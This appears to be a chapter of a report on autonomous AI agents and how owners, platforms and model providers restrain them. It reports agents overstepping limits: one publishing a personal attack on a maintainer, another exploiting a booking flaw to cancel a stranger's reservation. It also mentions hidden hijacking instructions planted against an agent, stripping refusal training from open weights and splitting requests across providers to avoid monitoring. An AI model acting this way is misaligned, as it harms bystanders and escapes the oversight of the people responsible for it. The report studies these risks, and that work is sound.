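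Shambaugh describes the effect on him in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, part of a series on his website, The Shamblog. He spent hours that day writing a public reply, which he thinks has protected his reputation "for now". He was unusually well prepared. He had been following OpenClaw, so he recognised the author as an agent and didn't fear that an obsessed stranger might come after him. He had also removed his details from the databases of companies that sell personal information.

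Then the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh says readers knew whom to blame at Ars Technica, which had a reputation to lose, whereas nobody knew who owned Rathbun.

### Who was behind the attack?

With a reader's help, Shambaugh put together a record of Rathbun's activity on GitHub. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. The record is good evidence that software was doing the work, since a person would have needed sleep. Shambaugh also considers it good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but the record would look the same if an owner had sent the agent one message telling it to attack him.

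Six days after the attack, the owner came forward anonymously. Their statement appears, with Shambaugh's analysis, in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The owner describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told Rathbun to find bugs, submit fixes, schedule its own reminders and blog often about its work, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it mentioned a comment on its code, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

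The owner says they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was posted. In one line of their statement, they write that they "did tell it what to say", but the lines around it suggest they left out a "not". When Rathbun reported the criticism it was getting, they answered only "you should act more professional". They had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

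They published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, which called Rathbun a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh is struck by how tame the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate prompts to trick it, and this file has none. The rule against being an asshole evidently didn't prevent the attack, which fits Pirch and colleagues' point that SOUL.md guides a model without enforcing anything.

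Shambaugh gives his own odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The 59 hours of activity; research and long posts produced too fast for a person; a writing style unlike the owner's; the owner's denial; an apology and no further attacks |
| The owner ordered the attack, or saw it and approved | 20% | An anonymous owner whose story nobody can check; no private logs; a chance to send messages throughout; six days of silence; possible motives such as attention or trolling |
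| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; research suggesting that people pose as agents on Moltbook |

The 75% covers two possibilities. The owner may have written the combative lines in SOUL.md, some of which have spelling mistakes that look human. Or the agent may have added them itself, since OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The owner says they don't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. They also say Rathbun spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh suspects it was a mixture of both.

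Much of the evidence for the first explanation fits the second equally well. An agent told to attack Shambaugh would also have written quickly, in a typical AI style, at any hour. The evidence that favours the first is mostly the owner's denial and the lack of an obvious motive, and the owner had good reason to play down their part. Rathbun commented that its owner had given it guidance only after the incident, but it said in the same comment that it had deployed itself, so its account is not very reliable. The odds are a reasonable personal judgement, but they depend heavily on how much one trusts an anonymous statement.

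The evidence for a human impostor is weaker still, since it relies partly on Li's doubtful 54% figure for Moltbook.

Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that someone had probably directed the agent, Rathbun, to write overheated blog posts, which would make a careless person responsible. The owner's statement partly supports this, since they did tell Rathbun to blog. They never explained why they kept it running for six more days. An accounting firm would have had clients and managers asking why the agent was still on. Rathbun's owner had no clients or managers to answer to, and Shambaugh didn't know whom to ask.

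### The gym booking

In a case from Australia, the agent's owner stood to gain from the harm. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Andrew Bird, head of AI at a firm there, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The gym's website limited how far ahead members could book, but the system behind it didn't enforce the limit. The agent discovered this and booked him in months ahead.

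Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the system let any user cancel anyone's reservation, and tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place. According to *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026), the agent reported that Bird had moved from fourth to third. Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. He then had it report the flaw. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says that he took over first place, but this doesn't fit the agent's message, and removing one person would have moved him up only one place.

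Almost everything known about the incident comes from Bird himself. He first described it in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, a post on the website of the AI company Affinda. It drew little notice until Australia's ABC News covered it on 10 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) draws on Bird's post and the ABC report. Bird has since deleted the post without explaining why. He also declined an interview with the BBC, whose report Press.lv published in Russian as *«Он хотел помочь». ИИ-агент взломал сайт фитнес-клуба*.

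Anthropic declined to comment, and the booking-software company said it doesn't discuss specific security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Nobody has identified the displaced gym member. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but IBTimes UK noted that no Australian regulator or police force had publicly called it an attack. Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, ASD (2026), issued advice in response, citing the ABC report for the events.

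The best outside evidence is an experiment by the security company Aikido, which built a simulated gym with similar flaws and ran the same model in OpenClaw ten times. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent got round the booking limit in nine runs and cancelled another (invented) user's reservation in two. Two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test makes Bird's story plausible but can't confirm that it happened.

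If the story is true, Bird's agent got him closer to what he wanted, unlike Summer Yue's agent, which deleted her emails and so gave her a strong reason to prevent a repeat. Bird seems to have been bothered by what his agent did, since he tried to reverse the cancellation and reported the flaw, but a less scrupulous owner could have kept the place. Self-interest might even lead such an owner to prefer an agent that jumps queues.

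### The load on volunteers

An agent can also burden other people without doing anything wrong. Even if Rathbun's code was correct, a volunteer had to review it and decide what to do. Suppose an agent submits 20 changes a day at 53 cents each, the average cost of an OpenClaw attempt in the ShellBench test. The owner pays $10.60 a day, and if a maintainer needs 15 minutes to read each change, volunteers lose five hours. Rejections cost the owner little, so the agent can keep submitting even if maintainers turn down nearly everything.

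Besides losing time, a project may end up with fewer trained maintainers if agents take the tasks that newcomers learn from, even if it gets slightly faster code in the short term. This harm doesn't depend on the quality of the agent's work, and better models would make it worse because they could complete more of these tasks.

Willison recalls an earlier incident in December 2025, when AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, wasted prominent open-source developers' time by sending them unwanted "acts of kindness". The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes volunteer communities as facing "an agentic tidal wave". These accounts don't measure how much of maintainers' time agents take up across open-source projects, which remains unclear.

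### What care is worth to the owner and to everyone else

Suppose careful set-up and supervision cost an owner $600 a year and reduce the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. An incident costs the owner $2,000 and other people $20,000. These figures are invented, and the gym member's lost place on a waiting list was worth less than $20,000.

| Expected cost per year | Without care | With care |
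|---|---|---|
| Care itself | $0 | $600 |
| Owner's losses | $200 | $40 |
| Other people's losses | $2,000 | $400 |
| Total | $2,200 | $1,040 |

Taking care costs the owner $600 and reduces their own expected losses by $160, leaving them $440 worse off. An owner who considers only their own losses will therefore skip it, even though it would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by $1,760, which is $1,160 more than it costs.

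The result changes if other people can make the owner pay. Let *t* be the chance that someone traces the agent to its owner, and suppose that outsiders then recover their full $20,000. An incident now costs the owner $2,000 + $20,000*t* on average. Care lowers the chance of an incident by 8 percentage points, so it is worth buying when

0.08 × (2,000 + 20,000*t*) ≥ 600,

which requires *t* to be at least 27.5%.

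This threshold assumes that outsiders recover their full loss. If they recover only half, it rises to 55%. If the owner has only $5,000 to pay them, care saves the owner at most $560 a year, which is less than the care costs, even when tracing is certain. How much victims can recover depends on the law.

Owners can also influence *t*. If there is a 50% chance of being traced and full recovery, a careful owner expects to pay $840 a year, including $600 for care. A careless owner who uses anonymous accounts to cut the chance of being traced to 5% expects to pay $300, plus the cost of hiding. Hiding is therefore cheaper than being careful if it costs less than $540 a year, so the threat of having to pay can make some owners more secretive instead of more careful.

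The separate accounts hid Rathbun's owner, though that may not have been why the owner set them up. Shambaugh found clues to the owner's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. Beyond those clues, he learned only what the owner chose to tell him about themselves. Bird's case became public because he wrote about it. Other incidents may be missing from the record because the owner stayed silent and nobody could trace the agent.

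The calculation also assumes that the same precautions protect everybody. But an owner can take only the precautions that protect themselves, as Rathbun's owner did with the virtual machine. Reading each blog post before it went up would have protected Shambaugh, but would have taken the owner's time and given them little in return.

Some people doubt that an agent is worth having with such precautions. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido, who argues that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous". That seems too strong for Rathbun, which could have kept fixing bugs while its posts waited for approval. Bird's problem was harder because he had no reason to think his agent could cancel other people's bookings, so he may not have thought to forbid it. A broader rule, such as requiring the agent to ask before any change that affects someone else, would have covered the case if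 the software had enforced it.

### What victims and platforms tried

matplotlib's restriction to human contributors did what it was meant to do, since it kept Rathbun's code out and saved Shambaugh from having to review it in detail. It didn't protect him from the agent's response, and enforcing it was what set off the attack. It also worked partly because Rathbun was easy to spot. Willison points out that its profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. An owner who removed the emoji and told the agent to write like a person might well have got past the rule. A person could also submit an agent's code under their own name, but then there would at least be someone to answer for it.

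Wikipedia's editors went further, as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports. In early March 2026 they identified the account TomWikiAssist as an AI agent and blocked it indefinitely for running bot scripts without approval. The agent admitted on its blog that the block followed Wikipedia's rules. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it also complained that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its topics, and wrote "I can't reply."

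The block stopped that account from editing Wikipedia but had no effect on what the agent published elsewhere. Volunteer editors also spent a lot of time discussing how to handle the account. A block applies to an account, so an owner who wanted to continue could try again under another name.

GitHub could have done more against Rathbun than Wikipedia could against TomWikiAssist, because it hosted both the agent's code and its blog. Suspending the account would probably also have taken down the attack. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record, and asked the owner to shut the agent down. The request worked and the account went quiet, but Shambaugh could make it only because the owner had contacted him.

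Commenters on Shambaugh's blog say that bystanders tried to sabotage Rathbun by posting, all over its GitHub pages, a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue, along with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. There is no sign that this stopped Rathbun, whose owner could switch to another company's model. The string may have hindered Shambaugh's own research, because chatbots kept breaking off when he asked them to look into his case, and the commenters suspected that the string was the cause.

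The gym's supplier had a more dependable remedy. A booking system that checks whether a cancellation comes from the person who made the reservation will stop both agents and dishonest members, without having to tell them apart. IBTimes UK writes that the gym's software now has "one fewer weakness", though the supplier hasn't said what it changed. ASD also advises organisations to test their software for flaws and check that users are who they claim to be. This puts the burden of prevention on the people whom agents might harm, including small businesses that have never heard of OpenClaw. It also works only for harms that pass through a system somebody controls, so it doesn't help against an insulting blog post.

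One of Mowshowitz's readers had expected publicity to restrain owners, and it had some effect. Rathbun's owner noticed the reaction, since their statement refers to "the mob", and they came forward, but only after six days. Because they stayed anonymous, any damage to their reputation fell on an account they could abandon.

Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and that require platforms to enforce this. In the calculation, such rules would raise *t*, perhaps enough to make taking care worthwhile. They would also burden people who don't run agents. A platform that can't reliably tell an agent from a person would have to check the identity of everyone who opens an account, including the many who have good reasons to write under another name.

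## Can the companies that sell model access restrain these agents?

Shambaugh couldn't find out who owned MJ Rathbun, but the companies whose models the agent used may well have known. People who buy model access need an account and usually a payment method, and whatever an agent reads or proposes passes through the provider's servers. A model provider can therefore do more than most outsiders to restrain a private agent. It can raise its prices, forbid some uses in its terms, monitor traffic and close accounts, or train its models to refuse some requests.

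### Anthropic and the flat-rate subscription

Anthropic sells Claude to individuals mainly through subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month and allow limited use, and through its API, which charges per token. In early 2026, many owners ran OpenClaw on a subscription by letting it reuse their Claude login. According to VentureBeat (2026), a $20 plan could run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars at API prices.

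PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Anthropic began to detect and block some outside programs in late January. In February it changed its terms to forbid outside programs from using subscription logins, and on 4 April it stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw. Owners could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but they had to pay by the token, through the API or by buying "extra usage". Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee.

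Anthropic said it was short of computing capacity. In an email to subscribers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), it blamed outside tools for an "outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, said it was putting customers of its own products and API first, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. He also had a technical complaint, which VentureBeat explains. Anthropic's own tools are built to reuse text that the model has already processed, a technique called caching. OpenClaw often failed to do this, so the same work used more of Anthropic's computing capacity.

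Steinberger objected that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed product and then locked out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin tried to dissuade the company but, he said, only delayed the change by a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) notes that the decision came within weeks of Steinberger's move to OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

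Steinberger now had a competitor's interest in the dispute, but his complaint has some merit. Claude Code remained part of the subscription, and in October Anthropic announced its own agent, which works without waiting for instructions, in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). The capacity explanation is also credible, because Anthropic had already tightened limits at busy times and Google had made a similar complaint in February. Both explanations are commercial and unrelated to how closely owners were watching their agents.

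The restriction soon loosened. By 21 April, OpenClaw reported that Anthropic's staff had again allowed it to work through Claude's command-line program, according to Clawdbytes (2026). In May, Anthropic announced that from 15 June subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. Usage through OpenClaw would draw on this credit at API prices, and unused credit would expire each month. Theo Browne, a developer with a popular YouTube channel, told users of several affected tools that their usage had been cut by a factor of 25.

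Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's announcement by offering new business customers two free months of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Private owners wouldn't have qualified for the offer, but some people who replied to the announcement said they were moving to Codex anyway.

Anthropic then dropped the plan on the day it was due to start. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reports in *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) that the reversal came two hours after the company had said the credit was in effect. Anthropic still says on its help page *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that outside apps draw on a subscriber's ordinary limits.

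In practice, whether a Claude subscription covers an agent's use depends on how the app connects. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the framework's guide to using Claude, owners can pay by the token or have OpenClaw work through a copy of Claude Code that is signed in to their subscription. A tool that signs in directly, without Claude Code, may cost more. In July, Invidious Musings' blog post *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in Pi, another open framework, that such use was billed per token. In late 2026, an owner could again run OpenClaw on a Claude subscription, but after so many changes in one year could hardly count on that lasting.

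### What an agent costs at current prices

Suppose an agent reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 in a day. These volumes are assumed, but the total is close to that of the busiest agent in the earlier estimates of token use. OpenClaw's guide gives the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The agent would cost

5 × $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $24 a day,

or $720 over thirty days.

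Caching can greatly reduce the daily cost. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for reuse and $0.20 per million to read it back. If the agent read nine tenths of its text from storage and stored the rest, the daily cost would fall to $7.40. Stored text lasts five minutes, so caching would help an agent in the middle of a long task, but the text would expire between checks if the agent woke every half hour to look for work.

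| How the owner pays | Cost per day | Cost per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, no caching | $24.00 | $720 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 90% of reading from cache | $7.40 | $222 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no caching | $12.00 | $360 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no caching, requests up to 100,000 tokens | $0.60 | $18 |
| Hosted open-weight model at an assumed $0.30 and $1.20 per million | $1.74 | $52 |
| Claude subscription | | $20 to $200, if the work fits within its limits |

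The first two rows help explain Cherny's complaint. At list prices, an agent that caches badly costs more than three times as much to run as one that caches well, and under a subscription Anthropic pays the difference. Some published figures are much higher. The Next Web says that one OpenClaw agent running all day can use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API access. At Opus 5.5's price, $1,000 would pay to read 250 million tokens, fifty times the volume in the example. A few owners may have reached that level in April, when prices were different, but it is a poor guide to what a typical agent costs.

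A bill of $720 a month would make most private owners reconsider, but it wouldn't necessarily make them supervise the agent. They could cut the bill by improving the caching, shortening the files that the agent reads each time it wakes, or switching to a cheaper model, and none of these adds human oversight of the agent's decisions. A cheaper model could also make the agent less safe. In the ShellBench test, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro broke safety requirements more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra.

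Prices also have little effect on short, harmful actions. Bird's agent needed only a few requests to cancel a stranger's gym booking, and publishing one insulting blog post costs very little. A charge per token mainly discourages people from running agents for a long time.

Metered billing also changes the provider's incentives. Under a flat subscription, Anthropic loses money on an agent that runs all night, so it has a reason to limit that agent. When the owner pays by the token, the owner has a reason to run the agent less, but the agent now brings in revenue, and the provider's main remaining reason to slow it down is a shortage of capacity.

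Since October, Anthropic has offered a version of metered billing with a built-in limit. *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists a credit of $100 or $200 a month for individuals on the Max plans and none for those on the cheaper Pro plan. An owner can claim the credit without adding a bank card. If they have bought no other credit, the agent's requests stop when it runs out. In the example, $200 would last about eight days without caching and 27 days with it. This is a firm limit on spending, much like the preloaded card Béchard's friend had in mind, but it doesn't affect what the agent does before the credit runs out.

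### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's access rules mostly govern who uses a login and through which program. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* says outside tools should preferably connect with an API key, and it prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity to the company's servers. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, which covers Claude Code, bars developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions and says Anthropic may enforce such restrictions without notice.

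The closest these rules come to addressing autonomy is a statement that subscription limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". An agent that works around the clock arguably doesn't fit that description. But its owner can connect the same agent with an API key and run it for as long as they can pay, so the rule protects the flat subscription price without limiting the agent's independence. Anthropic also lets subscribers use a non-interactive mode of Claude Code, which allows a program to start a job with nobody at the keyboard.

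Google's terms follow a similar pattern. Its coding tool, Antigravity, comes with a subscription. *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI*, a question on Google's developer forum, quotes a clause that banned using outside software to access the service and gave OpenClaw as its example. Google relaxed the rule on 1 December 2026. Other programs may now run an unmodified copy of Antigravity, even unattended, according to the developer Copes (2026) in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*. Google still forbids sharing accounts or taking the login out of Antigravity for use elsewhere.

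Under either company's access rules, an owner whose agent uses the wrong login breaks the terms even if they approve every step, and an owner can comply with the terms even if the agent runs while they are asleep.

### Suspensions at Google

Google provides the clearest case of a company punishing private owners. On 22 February 2026, people who paid for its AI Ultra plan reported losing access to a Gemini model after using OpenClaw. Some said they had also lost linked services such as Gmail (The Indian Express, *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in 'malicious usage'*, 2026). Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said a surge of "malicious usage" had made the service worse for everyone else. He described no other harm, and he admitted that some of those affected hadn't known that using OpenClaw this way was against the rules.

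One suspended user wrote in *Account Suspended (403 ToS) due to OpenClaw usage*, an appeal on Google's forum, that they had thought Google permitted OpenClaw because it offered a "Sign in with Google" button. They had since uninstalled OpenClaw's Google plug-in and promised to use a paid API key for outside tools. Steinberger called Google's response "draconian" and said he would probably remove support for Antigravity.

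The suspensions therefore worked quickly, at least on this owner and on the framework's developer. But Google was steering owners toward another way of paying. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that on 27 February Google let back in everyone it had restricted for using outside tools, and recommended API keys to people who wanted to use such tools with Gemini. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Google aimed to bring usage into line with its terms. An owner who switched to an API key could keep running the same agent with the same permissions.

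Customers have since pushed Google toward lighter penalties. In late November, a developer's entire Google account was suspended while he was trying to use Antigravity, and his post about it spread widely. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google blamed a mistake by its anti-hijacking system and said the suspension had nothing to do with AI. The incident still made developers wary. Copes quotes one who put off using Antigravity because he could lose his personal email if Google banned him, whereas a ban by one of its rivals would only take away a coding tool.

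Within days, Google promised that breaking Antigravity's rules would affect access to Antigravity alone, and that users could appeal (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*). The new terms are fairer to people whom Google suspends by mistake, but they also leave owners who break the rules on purpose with less to lose.

None of these suspensions was for harming an outsider. There is no sign that any provider took action over Bird's gym booking or Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

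### What the model refuses, and what a provider can't see

A model's refusals are the only one of these restraints that works on the content of a request before the agent acts. OpenClaw's guide mentions two categories of refusal in Sonnet 5.5, "cyber" and "frontier_llm". The second presumably covers building advanced language models. For owners who connect with an API key, OpenClaw has Anthropic pass refused requests to the older Sonnet 5, which may answer them.

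These categories concern the subject of a request, so a model can refuse to help with a cyberattack even if no one is monitoring its use. Refusals help less when the request is harmless but the agent chooses a harmful way to fulfil it. Bird's agent ran on one of Anthropic's models, and a model that refused to book gym classes would not be useful. In most of Aikido's simulated runs, the same model did not cancel other users' reservations. It may have shown restraint, or it may not have discovered that it could cancel them.

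Anthropic does restrict autonomy directly in Duet. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* reports that the agent must get approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file, and that it may not trade securities or move money between accounts even with approval. The accounting firm would want limits like these, and Anthropic applied them to a product for individual subscribers. Duet runs on Opus 5.5, which is also OpenClaw's default for new owners who choose Claude, but in OpenClaw the model can work with almost no approval rules.

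Anthropic can set these rules because it controls the framework as well as the model. With OpenClaw it supplies only the proposed actions, and it can't see whether anyone approved them before the owner's software carried them out. If it required proof of approval, an owner could change the open code to generate that proof automatically. Li's study of Moltbook showed that timing reveals little about who is in charge, so regular requests in the middle of the night would be weak evidence that nobody is present. A provider could refuse to propose payments or deletions to any outside framework, but this would also stop agents whose owners check every step.

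### Switching providers

An owner who dislikes one company's rules can usually keep the agent and change the model. In OpenClaw this takes one command, because the agent's memory and instructions are stored on the owner's machine. The guide to using Claude points readers to subscription-style plans from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. PiunikaWeb noted in February that OpenAI allowed outside tools while Anthropic and Google restricted them.

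In the ShellBench results, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did clearly better than the open-weight ones. If all three companies shut out private agents, owners would have to switch to noticeably worse models, at least for a while. But any company that kept selling would gain the customers the others had turned away, and owners with suitable hardware could also run an open-weight model themselves.

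Competition may do less to keep flat prices low. Axios expects every provider to move away from unlimited subscriptions eventually, because they all have to pay for the computing that agents use. Providers don't face the same pressure to keep rules about supervision, because a company that drops such a rule doesn't have to pay for the harm an agent does to a stranger unless the law makes it.

Using several providers, as Rathbun's owner did, also makes monitoring harder. An owner could do this without meaning to hide anything, for example by using a cheap model for routine checks and a better one for writing. One provider's model might collect personal details about a maintainer while another's receives only a short summary and a request for a strongly worded blog post. Neither request would look alarming by itself. A company such as OpenRouter, which sells many providers' models through one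 account, could see more of the pattern, but only if the owner sent everything through it.

A ban would still have been useful against Rathbun, whose owner seems to have been more inattentive than determined. Changing providers is easy, but the owner has to notice the ban and decide to do it. The agent ran for six more days after the attack. If the company supplying the model had suspended the account then, the agent would have stopped until its owner acted, unless they had already set up another model to take over.

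## What restraint is left when the model runs on the owner's machine?

If MJ Rathbun's owner had run an open-weight model on their own computer, no company could have stopped the agent by suspending an account. The owner would have downloaded the model once, and the framework would then have sent its requests to the model on that computer.

Setting this up isn't especially hard. For its *Hermes Agent CLI review*, Brethof AI ran Hermes Agent with an open model of its own.

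### What a provider can no longer do

Nobody meters a local model, so waking the agent every half hour costs only electricity. No outsider sees what it reads or proposes, and there is no account to close. The developer can't withdraw the model because it can't reach the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

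The same features attract owners with nothing to hide. Their mail doesn't have to pass through a model provider, and no company can change or retire the model they rely on. After Anthropic repeatedly changed its policy in 2026, wanting that is understandable.

A downloaded model still refuses some requests, but its refusals are a weaker restraint than those of a model whose company keeps the parameters private. The model learned to refuse in training, and that tendency is stored in the same parameters as everything else it learned. A company that keeps the parameters private can protect the tendency and add separate filters that check each request. Someone who has the parameters can change them to remove it, using far less computing than the original training because the rest of the model's knowledge stays in place. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with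 the parameters.

A person with bad intentions may not need to alter the model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks but complied after a few more attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test in which the open-weight Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

Some restraints don't depend on the model. GitHub can still close an agent's account, a well-built booking system can refuse to let a stranger cancel someone's reservation, and the owner can shut the agent down.

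### What fits on a home computer

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in fast memory, usually that of a graphics card. Developers often compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte. The memory needed is then roughly

gigabytes = billions of parameters × 0.5,

plus room for the text that the model is working on. Hermes needs a model that can take in at least 64,000 tokens, according to the German website ngo-online, which can add several gigabytes.

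Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 has a 35-billion-parameter version that fits on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The scores in the table come from the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| | Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
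|---|---|---|
| Memory for the parameters | 17.5 GB | 1,400 GB |
| RTX 5090 cards needed | 1 | 44 |
| Cost at $2,500 a card | $2,500 | $110,000 |
| Epoch's index, May 2026 | 144.9 | 151.6 (for the earlier Kimi K2.6) |

The total of 44 gaming cards gives an idea of the scale, though nobody would build such a machine. On the same index, the version of GPT-4 that was new when AutoGPT appeared scores 126.0, and GPT-5.5, a leading closed model in spring 2026, scores 158.2. A home computer can therefore run a much better model than the one behind the failures of 2023.

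The index is only a rough guide to agent tasks. A later Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, passed 36.6% of ShellBench attempts in OpenClaw, compared with about 60% for the best closed models. A model small enough for one gaming card would probably do worse. Mistral Small 3.2, which would fit on such a card, kept missing its 08:30 job in the experiment described earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more favourable to the large open models, judging Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

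Running costs are low once the owner has bought the card. If it draws 500 watts for eight hours a day and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is $24 a month. Spreading the card's price over three years adds about $69 a month, for a total of $93, compared with $52 for the hosted open-weight model in the earlier example. Cost is therefore a reason not to start running a model at home, which *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) calls "not realistic" for most hobbyists. But it gives someone who already owns the card little reason to turn the agent off, because another hour costs ten cents.

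### Renting an open model

Many owners of open agents instead rent an open-weight model from a host that can monitor and ban them. But a ban by one host has less effect than a ban by Anthropic, because other hosts may sell the same model. Epoch AI's data include Kimi models run by two American hosts, Fireworks and Together. An owner banned by one could switch to the other without settling for a worse model.

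Some hosts also promise to keep no record of requests. *How far behind are open models?* mentions that people who run private benchmarks choose such hosts to keep their questions secret. The lack of records also protects an ordinary owner's mail, but it prevents an investigator from later finding out what an agent was told.

An owner can also rent a bare server with graphics cards and run the weights on it. The server company wouldn't normally see the requests, though it could still switch off the machine.

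### How far open models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day by taking the highest-scoring open model then available and finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that model.

The "clearly better" condition is demanding, which makes the lag look short. Epoch redrew its benchmark results at random many times, recalculated the scores each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older leader in at least 5% of the draws. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind at release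 under the stricter rule.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers can't tune them for, and that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects instead criticises such comparisons for running models in simple set-ups rather than in the agent frameworks their developers train them in.

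AISI's July estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months covers only cyberattack skills and is based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older than itself. The second was a set of simulated networks, including one where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a closed model seven months older than itself that hadn't been a leader in cyber skills even then, so the estimate understates how far it trails.

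AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that the narrower gap might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That is near the upper end of AISI's range, although the two organisations used different tests.

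Models that run on home computers are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models on a single gaming card trailed the leading models by six to twelve months and cautioned that the real lag might be longer, according to a copy of its text on Longterm Wiki. The Qwen model in the table fits this estimate. It came out in February 2026 and scored lower than OpenAI's o3 had in April 2025, so it was at least ten months behind.

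Suppose only closed models can carry out a certain attack in January, and open models lag by six months. Until July, the companies that own the closed models can refuse requests, ban users and improve their filters. From July, anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open model that can carry out the attack, and nobody can take the copies back.

How much the six-month delay helps depends on the attack. If the attack relies on software flaws, defenders can use the better closed models to find and fix them first, but the fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The delay doesn't help against an insulting blog post, because open models can already write one.

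### Agents that pay for themselves

The owner of a local model can still switch it off, even though no provider can. Some developers want to remove the owner as well, by building agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. They usually use cryptocurrency, because a wallet requires only a secret key, not the proof of identity that a bank requires.

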